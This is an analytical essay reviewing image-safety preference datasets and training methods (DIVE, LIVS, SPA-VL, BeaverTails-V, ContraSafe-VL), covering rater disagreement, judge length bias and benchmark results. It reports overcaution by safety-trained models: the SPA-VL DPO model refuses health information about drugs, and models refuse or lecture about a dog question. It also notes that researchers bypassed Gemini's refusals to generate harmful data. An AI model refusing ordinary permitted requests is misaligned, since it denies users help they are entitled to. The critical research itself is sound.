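Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The differences between groups were real but small. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps were narrower when raters judged the harm to others.

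Most of the disagreement is therefore within groups. Agreement was 0.25 among women and 0.26 among Black raters, hardly higher than in the whole pool. Narrower groups sometimes agreed more, but the highest agreement for any combination of age and ethnicity was only 0.33, among Black raters aged 18 to 27. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. That may hold for groups, but with agreement this low, demographics seem to predict little about an individual's views. Even a perfectly informed model could not reliably use a person's age, gender and ethnicity to infer what they would ban.

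The choice of raters still affects the result. In one simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that the first five would flag and the others would pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 such images in the bias category, or about 6% of it, and a developer who recruits only from the majority would miss them.

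Two automatic classifiers and professional raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. An earlier study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), reports a figure of 25% for images that most experts rated safe but diverse raters rated unsafe. Such rates would probably be lower for a typical set of images, because DIVE's selection favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about. It cut the share that nearly all of those raters considered unsafe from about half in the contest to 11%.

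The raters' comments raise a problem for datasets that label images by their prompts. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that annotators often noticed bias and sexual content that the prompts barely mentioned. An image generated from one of Sage's safe rewrites could likewise offend someone even if nothing in the prompt suggests it would.

Rastogi and colleagues also used DIVE to test simulated raters directly on image safety. They asked a small VLM, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, to rate the images as a member of each demographic group. Its scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the human ratings, compared with 0.024 when the prompt mentioned no demographics. Much of this difference could come from how the prompts described the scale rather than from the persona. Only the demographic prompt defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the other gave just the range. A stronger model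 might do better, but 0.23 is far too low for the simulated raters to replace people.

### Letting residents choose the criteria

Researchers chose the categories of harm in both Sage and DIVE. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) let participants define what a good image is. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal on pictures of public spaces. Workshop participants produced 634 concepts, which the project merged into 35 criteria and then six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. "Safety" here refers to the place in the picture, such as whether a street is well lit, and not to whether the image is harmful.

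The dataset has 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images generated by SDXL. Eighteen annotators used a slider to show which of two images was better on up to three of the six criteria. DPO needs a single winner, so Mushkani and colleagues took a majority vote across the criteria. The process was designed to preserve different values, but this step produces the same binary label as every other dataset here. If the left image looks safer but the right image is more comfortable and inviting, the right image wins and the label doesn't record the safety judgement.

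After the new model was trained, participants preferred its image in about 700 of 2,200 comparisons, preferred the original model's in about 300, and were neutral in roughly half. The new model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably draw ramps or tactile paving. Two people who had joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference for either model. Two people are too few to prove anything, but the workshops may have brought the other participants' views closer together. If so, the result is weaker evidence of what Montreal's residents in general prefer.

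Training did not use the neutral answers. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a later account of the project, treats them as possible signs of ambiguity or conflict between values, and keeps them for analysis. Some may also result from using GPT-4o to write most of the prompts. Its prompts led to more neutral ratings than those written by participants, perhaps because they were less specific to the place.

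### Cost and coverage

Simulated people are cheap. Lei and colleagues list GPT-4.1-mini at $0.15 per thousand, presumably prompts, so writing all 44,100 would cost about $7. DIVE paid each rater $22.50, or about 45 cents per image rated. That comes to about $14,300 for the 637 people in the main analysis, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. LIVS has no published total cost, but it took 11 workshops, 34 interviews and five two-week rounds of annotation, in which each annotator made an average of about 2,000 comparisons.

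Sage represents people as GPT-4.1-mini describes them. This is enough to test whether a generator can follow different rules for different users, because the rules don't have to be realistic for that test. It is not evidence about what Christians or people with depression want.

DIVE represents real people, but only those who lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content. People most easily upset by such images had probably opted out. DIVE's ethnic groups are also broad. It counts Middle Eastern raters as "East Asian", and the five categories behind LiVO's 1/N rule also have no separate group for Middle Eastern people. LIVS covers only one city and one kind of picture, but within that scope it has the best claim to represent a community's values, because residents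 helped write the criteria as well as apply them.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that simulated personas can't replace participation, and proposes a check that would suit Sage. Researchers would give the same dilemmas to real people and to models assigned matching identities, including people whose traits suggest conflicting views, such as religious progressives. At DIVE's pay rate, a five-minute questionnaire about the seven categories would cost about $3 per person, or $3,000 for 1,000 people. Finding someone for every combination of religion and illness would be harder, and a parent would have to answer on behalf of the five-year-old.

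## Asking a vision-language model to choose between answers: SPA-VL

A VLM can choose between two written answers about an image. SPA-VL, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2024 and presented at CVPR in 2025, uses this method to build a dataset of 100,788 samples. The dataset covers 53 narrow types of harm, such as sexism, terrorism and copyright infringement. The judge is GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time. It is instructed to apply the same standard for all users, choosing the less harmful answer and using helpfulness to break ties.

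### From a search keyword to a chosen answer

To find images for each type of harm, Zhang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, using six keywords. Automatic filters removed pornography, near-duplicates, very small images and images with more than five words of text. People then inspected the remaining images for explicit material. Only the later steps were "fully automated", although the SPA-VL paper uses that phrase for the construction of the whole dataset.

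LAION's captions often don't match the pictures, so Google's VLM Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote a more detailed caption for each image. It also wrote an "easy" question about each image. In the copyright sample, the question is what would happen if the artist found out that someone had used the work without permission.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a text model, rewrote each easy question as a harder question and as a statement. The researchers had to use a prompt that overcame its refusals. The results are much more provocative than the easy questions. One hard question, written for a different image, asks what "twisted pleasure" someone could get from a terrorist attack. In one statement, the speaker announces a mission to persuade people that dangerous drugs are harmless.

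Zhang and colleagues then collected answers from 12 models, by their count. Ten are open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and QwenVL-Chat. The other two are versions of Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, one with its normal safeguards and one with them bypassed to produce some clearly bad answers. The researchers rated every answer with MD-Judge, a safety classifier from a benchmark for text-only language models. It classified as unsafe 4.0% of QwenVL-Chat's answers, 15.5% of LLaVA-1.5's and 49.0% of those from Gemini with its safeguards bypassed.

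SPA-VL sorted the 12 sources into five groups by these rates and drew two answers to each question, each from a different group. This makes the two answers more likely to differ in safety but doesn't guarantee it, because even the least safe source gave a safe answer about half the time.

GPT-4V received the image, the question and both answers, and chose the better one. For the copyright question, Zhang and colleagues print a chosen answer that describes how the artist might react, and a rejected one that begins "I would not care about the artist's feelings". These are labels by judgement, with three safeguards:

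- GPT-4V judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers kept the pair only if it made the same choice both times.
- They discarded ties.
- If GPT-4V declined to judge because the material was too harmful, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision decided instead.

The fallback to Gemini is the weakest of these. It probably covers some of the most harmful pairs, and Gemini also helped write the questions and sometimes wrote one of the answers. The paper doesn't report how many labels came from Gemini.

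The other two safeguards seem to have removed very few samples. The training set has 31,894 images with three prompts each, which allows at most 95,682 samples, and it contains 93,258. GPT-4V may have tied or contradicted itself on fewer than 3% of the pairs, which would be remarkably consistent. Alternatively, the researchers may have replaced many of the discarded pairs or dropped whole images from the count.

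### What decides the pairs that safety doesn't

MD-Judge's unsafe rates, 11.7% for the chosen answers and 42.2% for the rejected ones, limit how often safety could have decided the label. Let $c$ and $r$ be the unsafe rates of the chosen and rejected answers, and $b$ the share of pairs in which both answers are unsafe. The share of pairs whose halves differ in safety is then

$$d = (c - b) + (r - b) = c + r - 2b$$

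Since $b$ is between 0 and 11.7%, $d$ is between 30.5% and 53.9%. The true value is probably in the lower half of this range. If the two answers were unsafe independently of each other, $b$ would be 4.9% and $d$ about 44%, but a harmful question tends to draw unsafe answers from both models, which raises $b$ and lowers $d$.

So MD-Judge gave both answers the same rating in 46% to 69% of the pairs. Most of these are pairs of safe answers, which make up 46% to 58% of the dataset. The labels can still be right, because MD-Judge makes mistakes and GPT-4V may detect that one of two unsafe answers is worse, or that an answer is offensive only when read together with the image. But many labels must depend on helpfulness, the tie-break. In the terrorism example, the rejected answer condemns terrorism, and the paper marks it as "helpless", apparently meaning unhelpful.

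A judge that compares the helpfulness of two safe answers may simply prefer the longer one, as model judges often do. GPT-4V's instructions told it to ignore length, but the chosen answers average 626 characters and the rejected ones 519, a gap of 21%. (The paper gives no unit, but the average question has a length of 138, which only makes sense in characters.) The gap varies a great deal between categories:

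| Category | Chosen, unsafe (%) | Rejected, unsafe (%) | Pairs that differ in safety (%) | Chosen, length | Rejected, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and compliance | 9.8 | 31.5 | 22–41 | 905 | 647 |
| Risky financial practices | 9.1 | 30.6 | 21–40 | 933 | 685 |
| Unfair | 7.2 | 32.2 | 25–39 | 620 | 441 |
| Illegal activities | 13.8 | 49.2 | 35–63 | 568 | 531 |
| Security threats | 12.7 | 50.8 | 38–64 | 567 | 572 |
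| All | 11.7 | 42.2 | 31–54 | 626 | 519 |

The chosen answers are much longer than the rejected ones in the categories where safety determines the choice in the fewest pairs, but no longer than them for security threats. Across all 15 categories in the paper, the gap in unsafe rates between rejected and chosen answers has a correlation of −0.93 with the ratio of chosen to rejected length.

A preference for long answers would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. An unsafe answer about hacking can run to several paragraphs, while a good refusal may need only two sentences. That would shrink the length gap in the most dangerous categories regardless of whether GPT-4V favors long answers. Longer answers about finance may also be more helpful. The dataset is public, so anyone could separate these effects by comparing lengths only in pairs where both answers are safe.

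### Safety and helpfulness after training

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with DPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that needs a separate reward model. They used three safety tests. HarmEval, SPA-VL's own test set, has five questions for each of the 53 types of harm. MM-SafetyBench has harmful questions with and without images, and AdvBench has harmful requests in text only. A harder version of AdvBench adds an instruction to start the answer by agreeing. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

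| Model | HarmEval | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench | AdvBench, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2 | 20.5 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with DPO | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with PPO | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Matching the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini was impressive for a small open model in 2024. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the attacks are out of date. The figures are also the best of several runs. The DPO model in the table was trained on about 30,000 samples, and the one trained on 90,000 did slightly worse, giving unsafe answers to two of the 265 HarmEval questions.

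Like the Safer-Instruct evaluation, these tests reward blanket refusal, and some of the paper's examples suggest over-refusal. In one example, the question is which illegal drugs are most likely to cause catastrophic, lasting harm. The original LLaVA-1.5 named heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine and described the risks, as a health leaflet would. The DPO model declined to give any information about illegal substances "or their consequences", which Zhang and colleagues present as a reduction in harm.

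Another example shows a dog next to a sign saying that the dog ate some pretzels, with the question "What should be done to the dog?" After training on 30,000 samples, both models began by refusing to give advice, and the PPO model then suggested that the user seek help from a mental health professional. After training on 90,000 samples, both discussed the dog's health and diet, although the PPO model still began with a lecture about punishing dogs. Two examples are too few to show how common such refusals are, and the paper doesn't test the models on a set of harmless questions that look harmful.

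SPA-VL does test helpfulness in other ways. On 100 ordinary text prompts, GPT-4 scored both fully trained models at 70, where about 50 means no change. On HelpEval, a set of 265 questions about images, GPT-4V compared the trained models' answers with its own. When both answers were safe, the PPO model won 71.0% of the time and the DPO model 50.6%.

A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to have been more useful than GPT-4V in general. HelpEval consists mostly of opinion questions and instructions, so a model can do well on it without being good at interpreting images. The model had also trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4V's preferences, and GPT-4V then judged the test. However, the researchers found that GPT-4V tended to favour its own answers when two were equally helpful, and people agreed with its verdict on all 265 comparisons they checked. The PPO model had probably learned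 to write the long, orderly lists of advice that both GPT-4V and people liked.

Training on SPA-VL made LLaVA-1.5 somewhat worse at recognizing what is in a picture. On POPE, which tests whether a VLM reports objects that aren't there, its score fell from 85.9 to 78.6 after DPO with 30,000 samples. That was also the model that did best on safety. PPO with 90,000 samples reduced the score to 82.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not decline significantly. This is fair for their other seven benchmarks, where no score fell by more than four points, but less so for POPE, where the DPO model lost about seven.

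### How many samples, from which models

The researchers repeated the training with smaller parts of the dataset. Lower scores are better in the first four columns of results, and higher scores are better for HelpEval.

| Samples | HarmEval, DPO | HarmEval, PPO | Harder AdvBench, DPO | Harder AdvBench, PPO | HelpEval, DPO | HelpEval, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 24.1 | 19.0 |
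| 1,000 | 26.0 | 41.9 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 40.0 | 85.8 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 40.9 | 67.6 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 45.7 | 52.1 |
| 90,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 50.6 | 71.0 |

These results follow a sensible pattern, unlike those for AlignGuard. Nearly all of the gain in safety came from the first 10,000 samples, and DPO needed less data than PPO to achieve it. The remaining samples mostly helped the model be useful while staying safe, as with the dog. But the PPO model's HelpEval score fell by 15 points between 10,000 and 30,000 samples before rising again, so a single run at each size isn't enough to measure this effect precisely.

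SPA-VL also reports an experiment that used DPO on about 10,000 samples and varied which models supplied the answers. On the harder version of AdvBench, 65.4% of the trained model's answers were unsafe when the pairs came from three of the safest sources, and 60.8% when they came from the five least safe. The unsafe share fell to 35.0% with a mixture of five relatively safe sources, and to 6.5% with all 12 sources.

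Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on both good and bad answers. The result for the safest sources supports this. Two answers from safe models will usually both be safe, so the label mostly reflects which is more helpful, and the model learns little about harm from it. By the calculation above, roughly half of SPA-VL's pairs are of this kind, which may be why 10,000 samples affected safety about as much as 90,000.

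Their explanation for the other extreme is weaker. They write that pairs from the least safe sources can't make a model safe, because it never sees good answers. Yet training on those pairs cut the share of unsafe answers on HarmEval from 44.2% to 7.2%. MD-Judge rated only 23% to 49% of those sources' answers unsafe, so GPT-4V usually had a safe answer to choose. The groups also differ in the number of models, so part of the advantage of using all 12 may come from the variety of styles. The researchers also didn't train a model to imitate only the chosen answers, which would have shown directly how much the rejected ones contribute.

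The type of question mattered less. Training on a mixture of easy questions, hard questions and statements left 0.4% of answers on HarmEval unsafe, compared with 0.8% for hard questions alone, a difference of one answer. Training on statements alone left 8.7% unsafe on HarmEval but 5.0% on the harder AdvBench, the best result on that benchmark. AdvBench's requests are instructions, which are closer in form to statements than to questions.

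DPO on SPA-VL also reduced the share of unsafe answers on HarmEval for other models, from 26.0% to 0.8% for InternLM-XComposer and from 7.6% to 3.0% for QwenVL-Chat. QwenVL-Chat had the lowest unsafe rate of all the sources of SPA-VL's answers, so it had less to learn from the others.

### Checking GPT-4V's choices

To check the labels, people compared GPT-4V's choices with their own on 530 pairs for each type of prompt. The choices matched on 96.7% of the pairs for easy questions, 97.7% for hard questions and 93.8% for statements.

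These rates are much higher than the rates at which people usually agree with each other. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset for text, crowdworkers agreed on which answer was less harmful only 60.9% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62.4% of the time. They agreed 81.7% of the time when they only had to say whether a single answer was safe.

SPA-VL's pairs should be easier to judge, because the answers come from models with different safety records and GPT-4V had already rejected ties. That may not be enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points, because many of the pairs contain two safe answers. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or whether they could see GPT-4V's choice before making their own. If they could, the figures measure how often people found its choice acceptable, which is a much easier standard to meet.

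### BeaverTails-V: separate labels for safety and helpfulness

SPA-VL's single label doesn't record why an answer won. A developer who wants a different balance between safety and helpfulness would have to label the pairs again. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each pair two labels, one for the safer answer and one for the more helpful one. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts in 20 categories of harm.

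Ji and colleagues collected images from the search engine Yandex. GPT-4 suggested search keywords, then people refined them and filtered the results by hand. An open VLM wrote eight prompts for each image, and several other VLMs answered them. SPA-VL pairs answers from sources with different safety records, but Ji and colleagues picked one answer at random and paired it with the answer least similar in meaning, according to a text-embedding model.

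GPT-4o probably labelled the answers in *Safe RLHF-V*, while human experts rated the severity of the images. The paper's account of the labelling begins by claiming that GPT-4o is as accurate and consistent as human annotators, and it mentions no people who compared answers. However, the paper's title refers to human feedback, and *SGM* (2025), which reuses the images, describes the labels as human preference annotations. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), an earlier text dataset that inspired the labels, used people and AI together. Within two years, this family of datasets seems to have moved from crowdworkers to a mix of people and AI, and then to a model.

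The two labels are not fully independent. Safety scores run from −3 to 3, and a plain refusal gets 0 or 1. Only a refusal with serious advice or a detailed explanation can get 2 or 3, so a longer and more useful refusal counts as safer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how to manipulate colleagues unnoticed. The judge rates several paragraphs about ethical ways to influence people as safer than "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", though the short refusal contains nothing harmful.

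Training fits a reward model $R$ to the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ to the safety labels. The aim is to maximize the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero.

Comparisons alone can't determine which cost counts as zero, because adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave all the differences, and so all the predicted preferences, unchanged. The cost model therefore also learns from a safe-or-unsafe label on each answer, which pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it.

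The training problem then becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's answers, and $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. Suppose a change in the model's behaviour adds 1 to the reward and 0.6 to the cost. With $\lambda = 1$, the change is worthwhile, because 1 − 0.6 is positive. With $\lambda = 2$, it isn't, because 1 − 1.2 is negative. The method raises $\lambda$ while the model's answers are too harmful and lowers it once they are safe enough. Ji and colleagues found that training could collapse if $\lambda$ grew freely, so they set an upper limit. In their runs, $\lambda$ quickly reached the limit, stayed there while the model became safer, and finally fell to zero.

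GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the original models' answers, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. On BeaverTails-V's test questions, LLaVA-1.5 trained on both the safety and helpfulness labels had a win rate of 0.579 for safety and 0.770 for helpfulness. Training with PPO on the safety label alone gave a safety win rate of 0.957. Training with DPO on the helpfulness label alone made answers less safe than the original model's, with a safety win rate of 0.235.

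Using both labels helps balance safety and helpfulness. With the newer model Qwen2-VL on SPA-VL's questions, PPO on the safety label alone reduced helpfulness to 0.456, while training on both labels raised safety to 0.683 and helpfulness to 0.626. The paper's headline gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to the starting value of 0.5, so they correspond to win rates of about 0.67, not to reductions in the share of unsafe answers.

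All of these comparisons depend on GPT-4o, which probably also produced the training labels. They also leave out the most relevant baseline, a model trained on a single label that combines safety and helpfulness, as in SPA-VL. Ji and colleagues show that an adjustable $\lambda$ works better than a fixed one, which gave good results on both measures only when they chose its value carefully. This supports their training method, which needs separate labels, but it doesn't show that separate labels would help with ordinary DPO.

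The safety comparisons were also harder to learn. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of the helpfulness labels correctly, while the cost model predicted only 54.5% of the safety labels, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. At that size, the cost model also classified 89.7% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so it was more accurate on this yes-or-no question than on the comparison. The crowdworkers had also found the yes-or-no question easier.

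Researchers still train on both datasets, and SPA-VL is also a baseline for newer ones. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses about 30,000 examples from BeaverTails-V. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) trains current models such as Qwen3.5 on 3,000 samples from the two datasets, half harmful and half benign. It uses one model to provide the training rewards and another, GPT-6 Luna, as the main judge of safety and refusals. This reduces the risk that a model scores well only because it has learned its judge's biases.

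Ji and colleagues mainly object that SPA-VL's images hardly matter. They gave two VLMs the questions from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, with and without the images, and had GPT-4o count the unsafe answers. For Qwen2-VL, adding the image raised the unsafe rate from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V. But for LLaVA-1.5 the increases were similar, at 19 percentage points on SPA-VL and 22 on BeaverTails-V. SPA-VL's images do have some effect, but many of its questions are harmful whatever the picture shows, so a model could learn to refuse them from the text alone.

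## The same question with two different images: ContraSafe-VL

Models can also learn from the text alone when the preference data isn't about safety. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small VLM with DPO on 10,000 general preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two models got similar scores on a test of hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the picture. According to *VLSBench* (2024), the question in many safety tests reveals what is risky about the image, and simple fine-tuning on text is enough for those tests.

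In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset in which the image has to matter. It has 53,101 queries, each with an image and a text. Of these, 20,230 form 10,115 image pairs. The two queries in a pair have exactly the same text, but one image makes the request safe and the other makes it unsafe. Every query has a chosen and a rejected answer, as in SPA-VL.

### When the picture decides

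One question in the paper is about what someone needs "to shoot a group of people from a long distance". If the picture shows a camera on a tripod, the user is asking about lenses and a refusal would be absurd, but if it shows a rifle, the user is asking for help with a massacre.

An ordinary safety dataset might contain only the rifle version, with a refusal as the preferred answer. A model could fit that preference by linking the refusal to the rifle, or just to the words "shoot" and "people". If the dataset also contains the camera version, with a helpful answer preferred, the model can't fit both preferences using the words alone.

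Wu and colleagues want to prevent two opposite mistakes. A model may ignore the image and, for instance, help plan an "event" when the image shows a riot. It may also give the image too much weight and refuse to write an article condemning domestic violence because the image is upsetting.

The first mistake was very common in 2024. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models with requests that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as practising running on a walkway or at the edge of a cliff. When answering users' questions, GPT-4o responded appropriately in 98.8% of the safe settings but only 19.8% of the unsafe ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 43.5% in the unsafe settings. Asking the models to reason about safety first raised the average but made them overcautious in safe settings.

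*VSCBench* (2025) has 3,600 image-text pairs for testing both mistakes. What Wu and colleagues add is to use this kind of contrast for training.

### Making an image pair

The images come from SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and two general collections. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight VLM, did most of the writing and checking. Wu and colleagues used only open-weight models for this work because proprietary ones may refuse to write harmful questions or to edit images to make them dangerous.

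The pipeline has four steps:

1. Qwen3-VL receives five images and ten examples that people wrote to provoke unsafe answers. It picks suitable images and writes questions for them.
2. The same model judges each question without the image and discards those that are clearly risky. It then judges the question with the image and keeps those that have become unsafe. It also writes safe queries whose images could be edited to make them unsafe.
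3. Qwen3-VL writes an editing instruction, such as replacing the rifle with a camera, and an image editor carries it out. Qwen3-VL checks that the edit followed the instruction, has no obvious flaws and still makes sense with the question.
4. Three models vote on whether each query is safe, before and after the edit. Wu and colleagues keep the pair only if the majority calls one version safe and the other unsafe.

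Images are edited both from unsafe to safe and from safe to unsafe, because image editors leave traces. If the edited image were always the safe one, a model could tell the two apart by detecting those traces and ignore the rifle. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) warns about this shortcut when training always favours the same side of an edited pair.

How well the remedy works depends on how evenly the edits are split between the two directions. With an even split, traces of editing carry no information about the label. If 80% of the edits went from unsafe to safe, a model could still label 80% of the images correctly from the traces alone. The paper's main text doesn't give the split.

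For the earlier *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) only turned unsafe images into safe ones, because they found that these edits looked more realistic than the reverse. An unsafe image usually has one thing wrong with it, while a safe image can become unsafe in many ways. If the newer editor shows the same difference in realism, ContraSafe-VL's safe-to-unsafe images may look less natural than the others, and the editing traces could still differ between the two labels.

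This kind of editing often failed for Helbling and colleagues. A checking model rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers then rejected 23% of those that passed. If 23% of ContraSafe-VL's pairs were also faulty, that would be about 2,300 pairs. The true number could be much lower, because ContraSafe-VL's three-model vote is an extra filter that Helbling and colleagues did not have.

The vote bases each label on judgement instead of on how the example was constructed, so it should remove edits that fail to change the safety of the request. But the main text doesn't report that people checked the final labels. In the pipeline it describes, people only write the examples for the first step.

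The other 32,871 queries broaden the coverage. Models wrote them for both original and edited images, and the same three judges labelled them. Coverage is still uneven. Violence and illegal acts make up 59% of the unsafe queries, while intellectual property has only 103.

### Nine answers and two scores

Nine VLMs each answered every query. Qwen3.5-397B, which is also one of the three judges, compared pairs of answers for harmlessness and for helpfulness, seeing each pair in both orders. Wu and colleagues trained two reward models on these comparisons and used them to score all nine answers. The combined score is

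$$S = \lambda\,\hat h + (1-\lambda)\,\hat u$$

where $\hat h$ is the harmlessness score and $\hat u$ the helpfulness score, both rescaled to have the same average and spread. The answer with the highest combined score becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other eight.

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.8 for two of the three trained models and 0.9 for the third. This small difference can change which answer gets the higher combined score. Suppose a curt refusal scores 1.0 for harmlessness and −1.5 for helpfulness, and a careful, informative answer scores 0.4 and 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the informative answer scores higher, 0.52 to 0.50, but with $\lambda = 0.9$, the refusal does, 0.75 to 0.46.

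ContraSafe-VL picks the rejected answer at random, so some of its labels are nearly arbitrary. One time in eight, the rejected answer is the second best of the nine. The pipeline as described sets no minimum gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, whereas SPA-VL at least discarded ties.

### A loss that compares images

Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same query. Wu and colleagues add a second loss, taken from Wang, Zhou and colleagues, that keeps the question and answer fixed and compares two images. Write $q$ for the question, $m$ for the image that belongs with the chosen answer $y$, and $m'$ for the other image in the pair. With $\rho(y; m, q)$ as the log-ratio from the DPO loss, now given both the image and the question, the added loss is

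$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y; m, q) - \rho(y; m', q)]\big)$$

CoPO stands for conditional preference optimization. Suppose $y$ is a refusal to help with the shooting, $m$ shows the rifle, $m'$ shows the camera and $\beta = 0.1$. If training has raised the log-ratio of the refusal to +3 with both images, the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as before training. A model therefore cannot lower this loss by refusing more often regardless of the image. If the log-ratio is +3 with the rifle and −2 with the camera, the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

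The loss also trains the model to make the chosen answer for the camera, perhaps some advice on lenses, more likely with the camera image than with the rifle image. Neither image is preferred overall, so the model is less likely to learn to reject images for their style.

However, the model can reduce this loss more easily by matching descriptions to images, without getting better at judging danger. An answer that mentions "the rifle in your photo" is more likely with the rifle picture because it describes that picture. *mDPO* used the loss to improve this matching, and its full method cut the share of hallucinated answers from 56% with ordinary DPO to 42% for the smaller of two models.

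Wang, Zhou and colleagues included a third term to stop the probability of the chosen answer from falling during training. Wu and colleagues omitted it but added a small amount of ordinary training to imitate the chosen answers, which probably has a similar effect.

### Safety scores on three models

Wu and colleagues first trained each of three VLMs, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate 20,000 chosen answers from ContraSafe-VL. They then trained separate copies on ContraSafe-VL's preference data and on four rival datasets. These were RLHF-V, which mainly targets hallucination; MM-RLHF, which is for general alignment; SPA-VL; and BeaverTails-V, which the researchers call Safe RLHF-V after its training method.

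The table shows the average percentage of answers that SingGuard-8B, a safety classifier, rated harmless on eight tests.

| Training | Qwen2-VL | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 80.8 | 92.0 |
| Imitation of ContraSafe-VL answers | 87.1 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| then RLHF-V | 87.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| then MM-RLHF | 95.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| then SPA-VL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| then Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
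| then ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

ContraSafe-VL has the highest average on all three models, but it leads the runner-up by only 1.4, 0.8 and 1.1 points. The paper's text highlights leads of 6 to 10 points over RLHF-V, which is a weak baseline in a safety test.

ContraSafe-VL has its clearest advantage on VLSBench, where it beats the best rival by 4.2, 3.8 and 2.7 points. This fits the theory, because VLSBench questions don't reveal the risk in the image, so training on image pairs should help most there. Without VLSBench, the lead in the average for InternVL3.5 would shrink from 0.8 to about 0.4 points.

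ContraSafe-VL scores lower than the alternatives on some individual tests. With Qwen2-VL, MM-RLHF does better by two answers out of 265 on SPA-VL's own test, and slightly better on Hades, a test of harmful images. With InternVL3.5, Safe RLHF-V is a point ahead on the jailbreak test JailBreakV. The largest gap is on JailBreakV with Qwen3-VL, where SPA-VL scores 84.3 and ContraSafe-VL scores 79.6.

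Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models, already had much of its safety before this training, with a score of 92.0. Imitation lowered the score to 90.5. More than half of the final gain over the original model comes from JailBreakV alone, where the score rose from 60.0 to 79.6.

ContraSafe-VL mostly preserved the models' general ability. The average score on three tests of visual understanding and mathematics fell by about one point for Qwen2-VL and half a point for Qwen3-VL, and rose by 0.8 points for InternVL3.5. Three of the four competing methods preserved ability slightly better on Qwen2-VL, but ContraSafe-VL was clearly the best of the five on Qwen3-VL, mainly because the others lost more on mathematics.

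### An uneven comparison

The comparisons all start with a model already trained on ContraSafe-VL, then train it on a rival dataset. This could improve the rival datasets' results, since part of the model's safety comes from ContraSafe-VL's answers. It could also worsen them, because ContraSafe-VL's preference data continues in the style of the first stage and the rival data does not. The table therefore doesn't show what SPA-VL or BeaverTails-V would achieve alone.

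Only the training on ContraSafe-VL uses the image-comparing loss, so its lead could come from the loss as much as from the data. The loss doesn't strictly need the matched image pairs that the other datasets lack. *mDPO* uses a random crop of the first image as the second, and a developer could make such crops for SPA-VL in minutes. Training on SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V with this loss and random crops would have been a fairer test.

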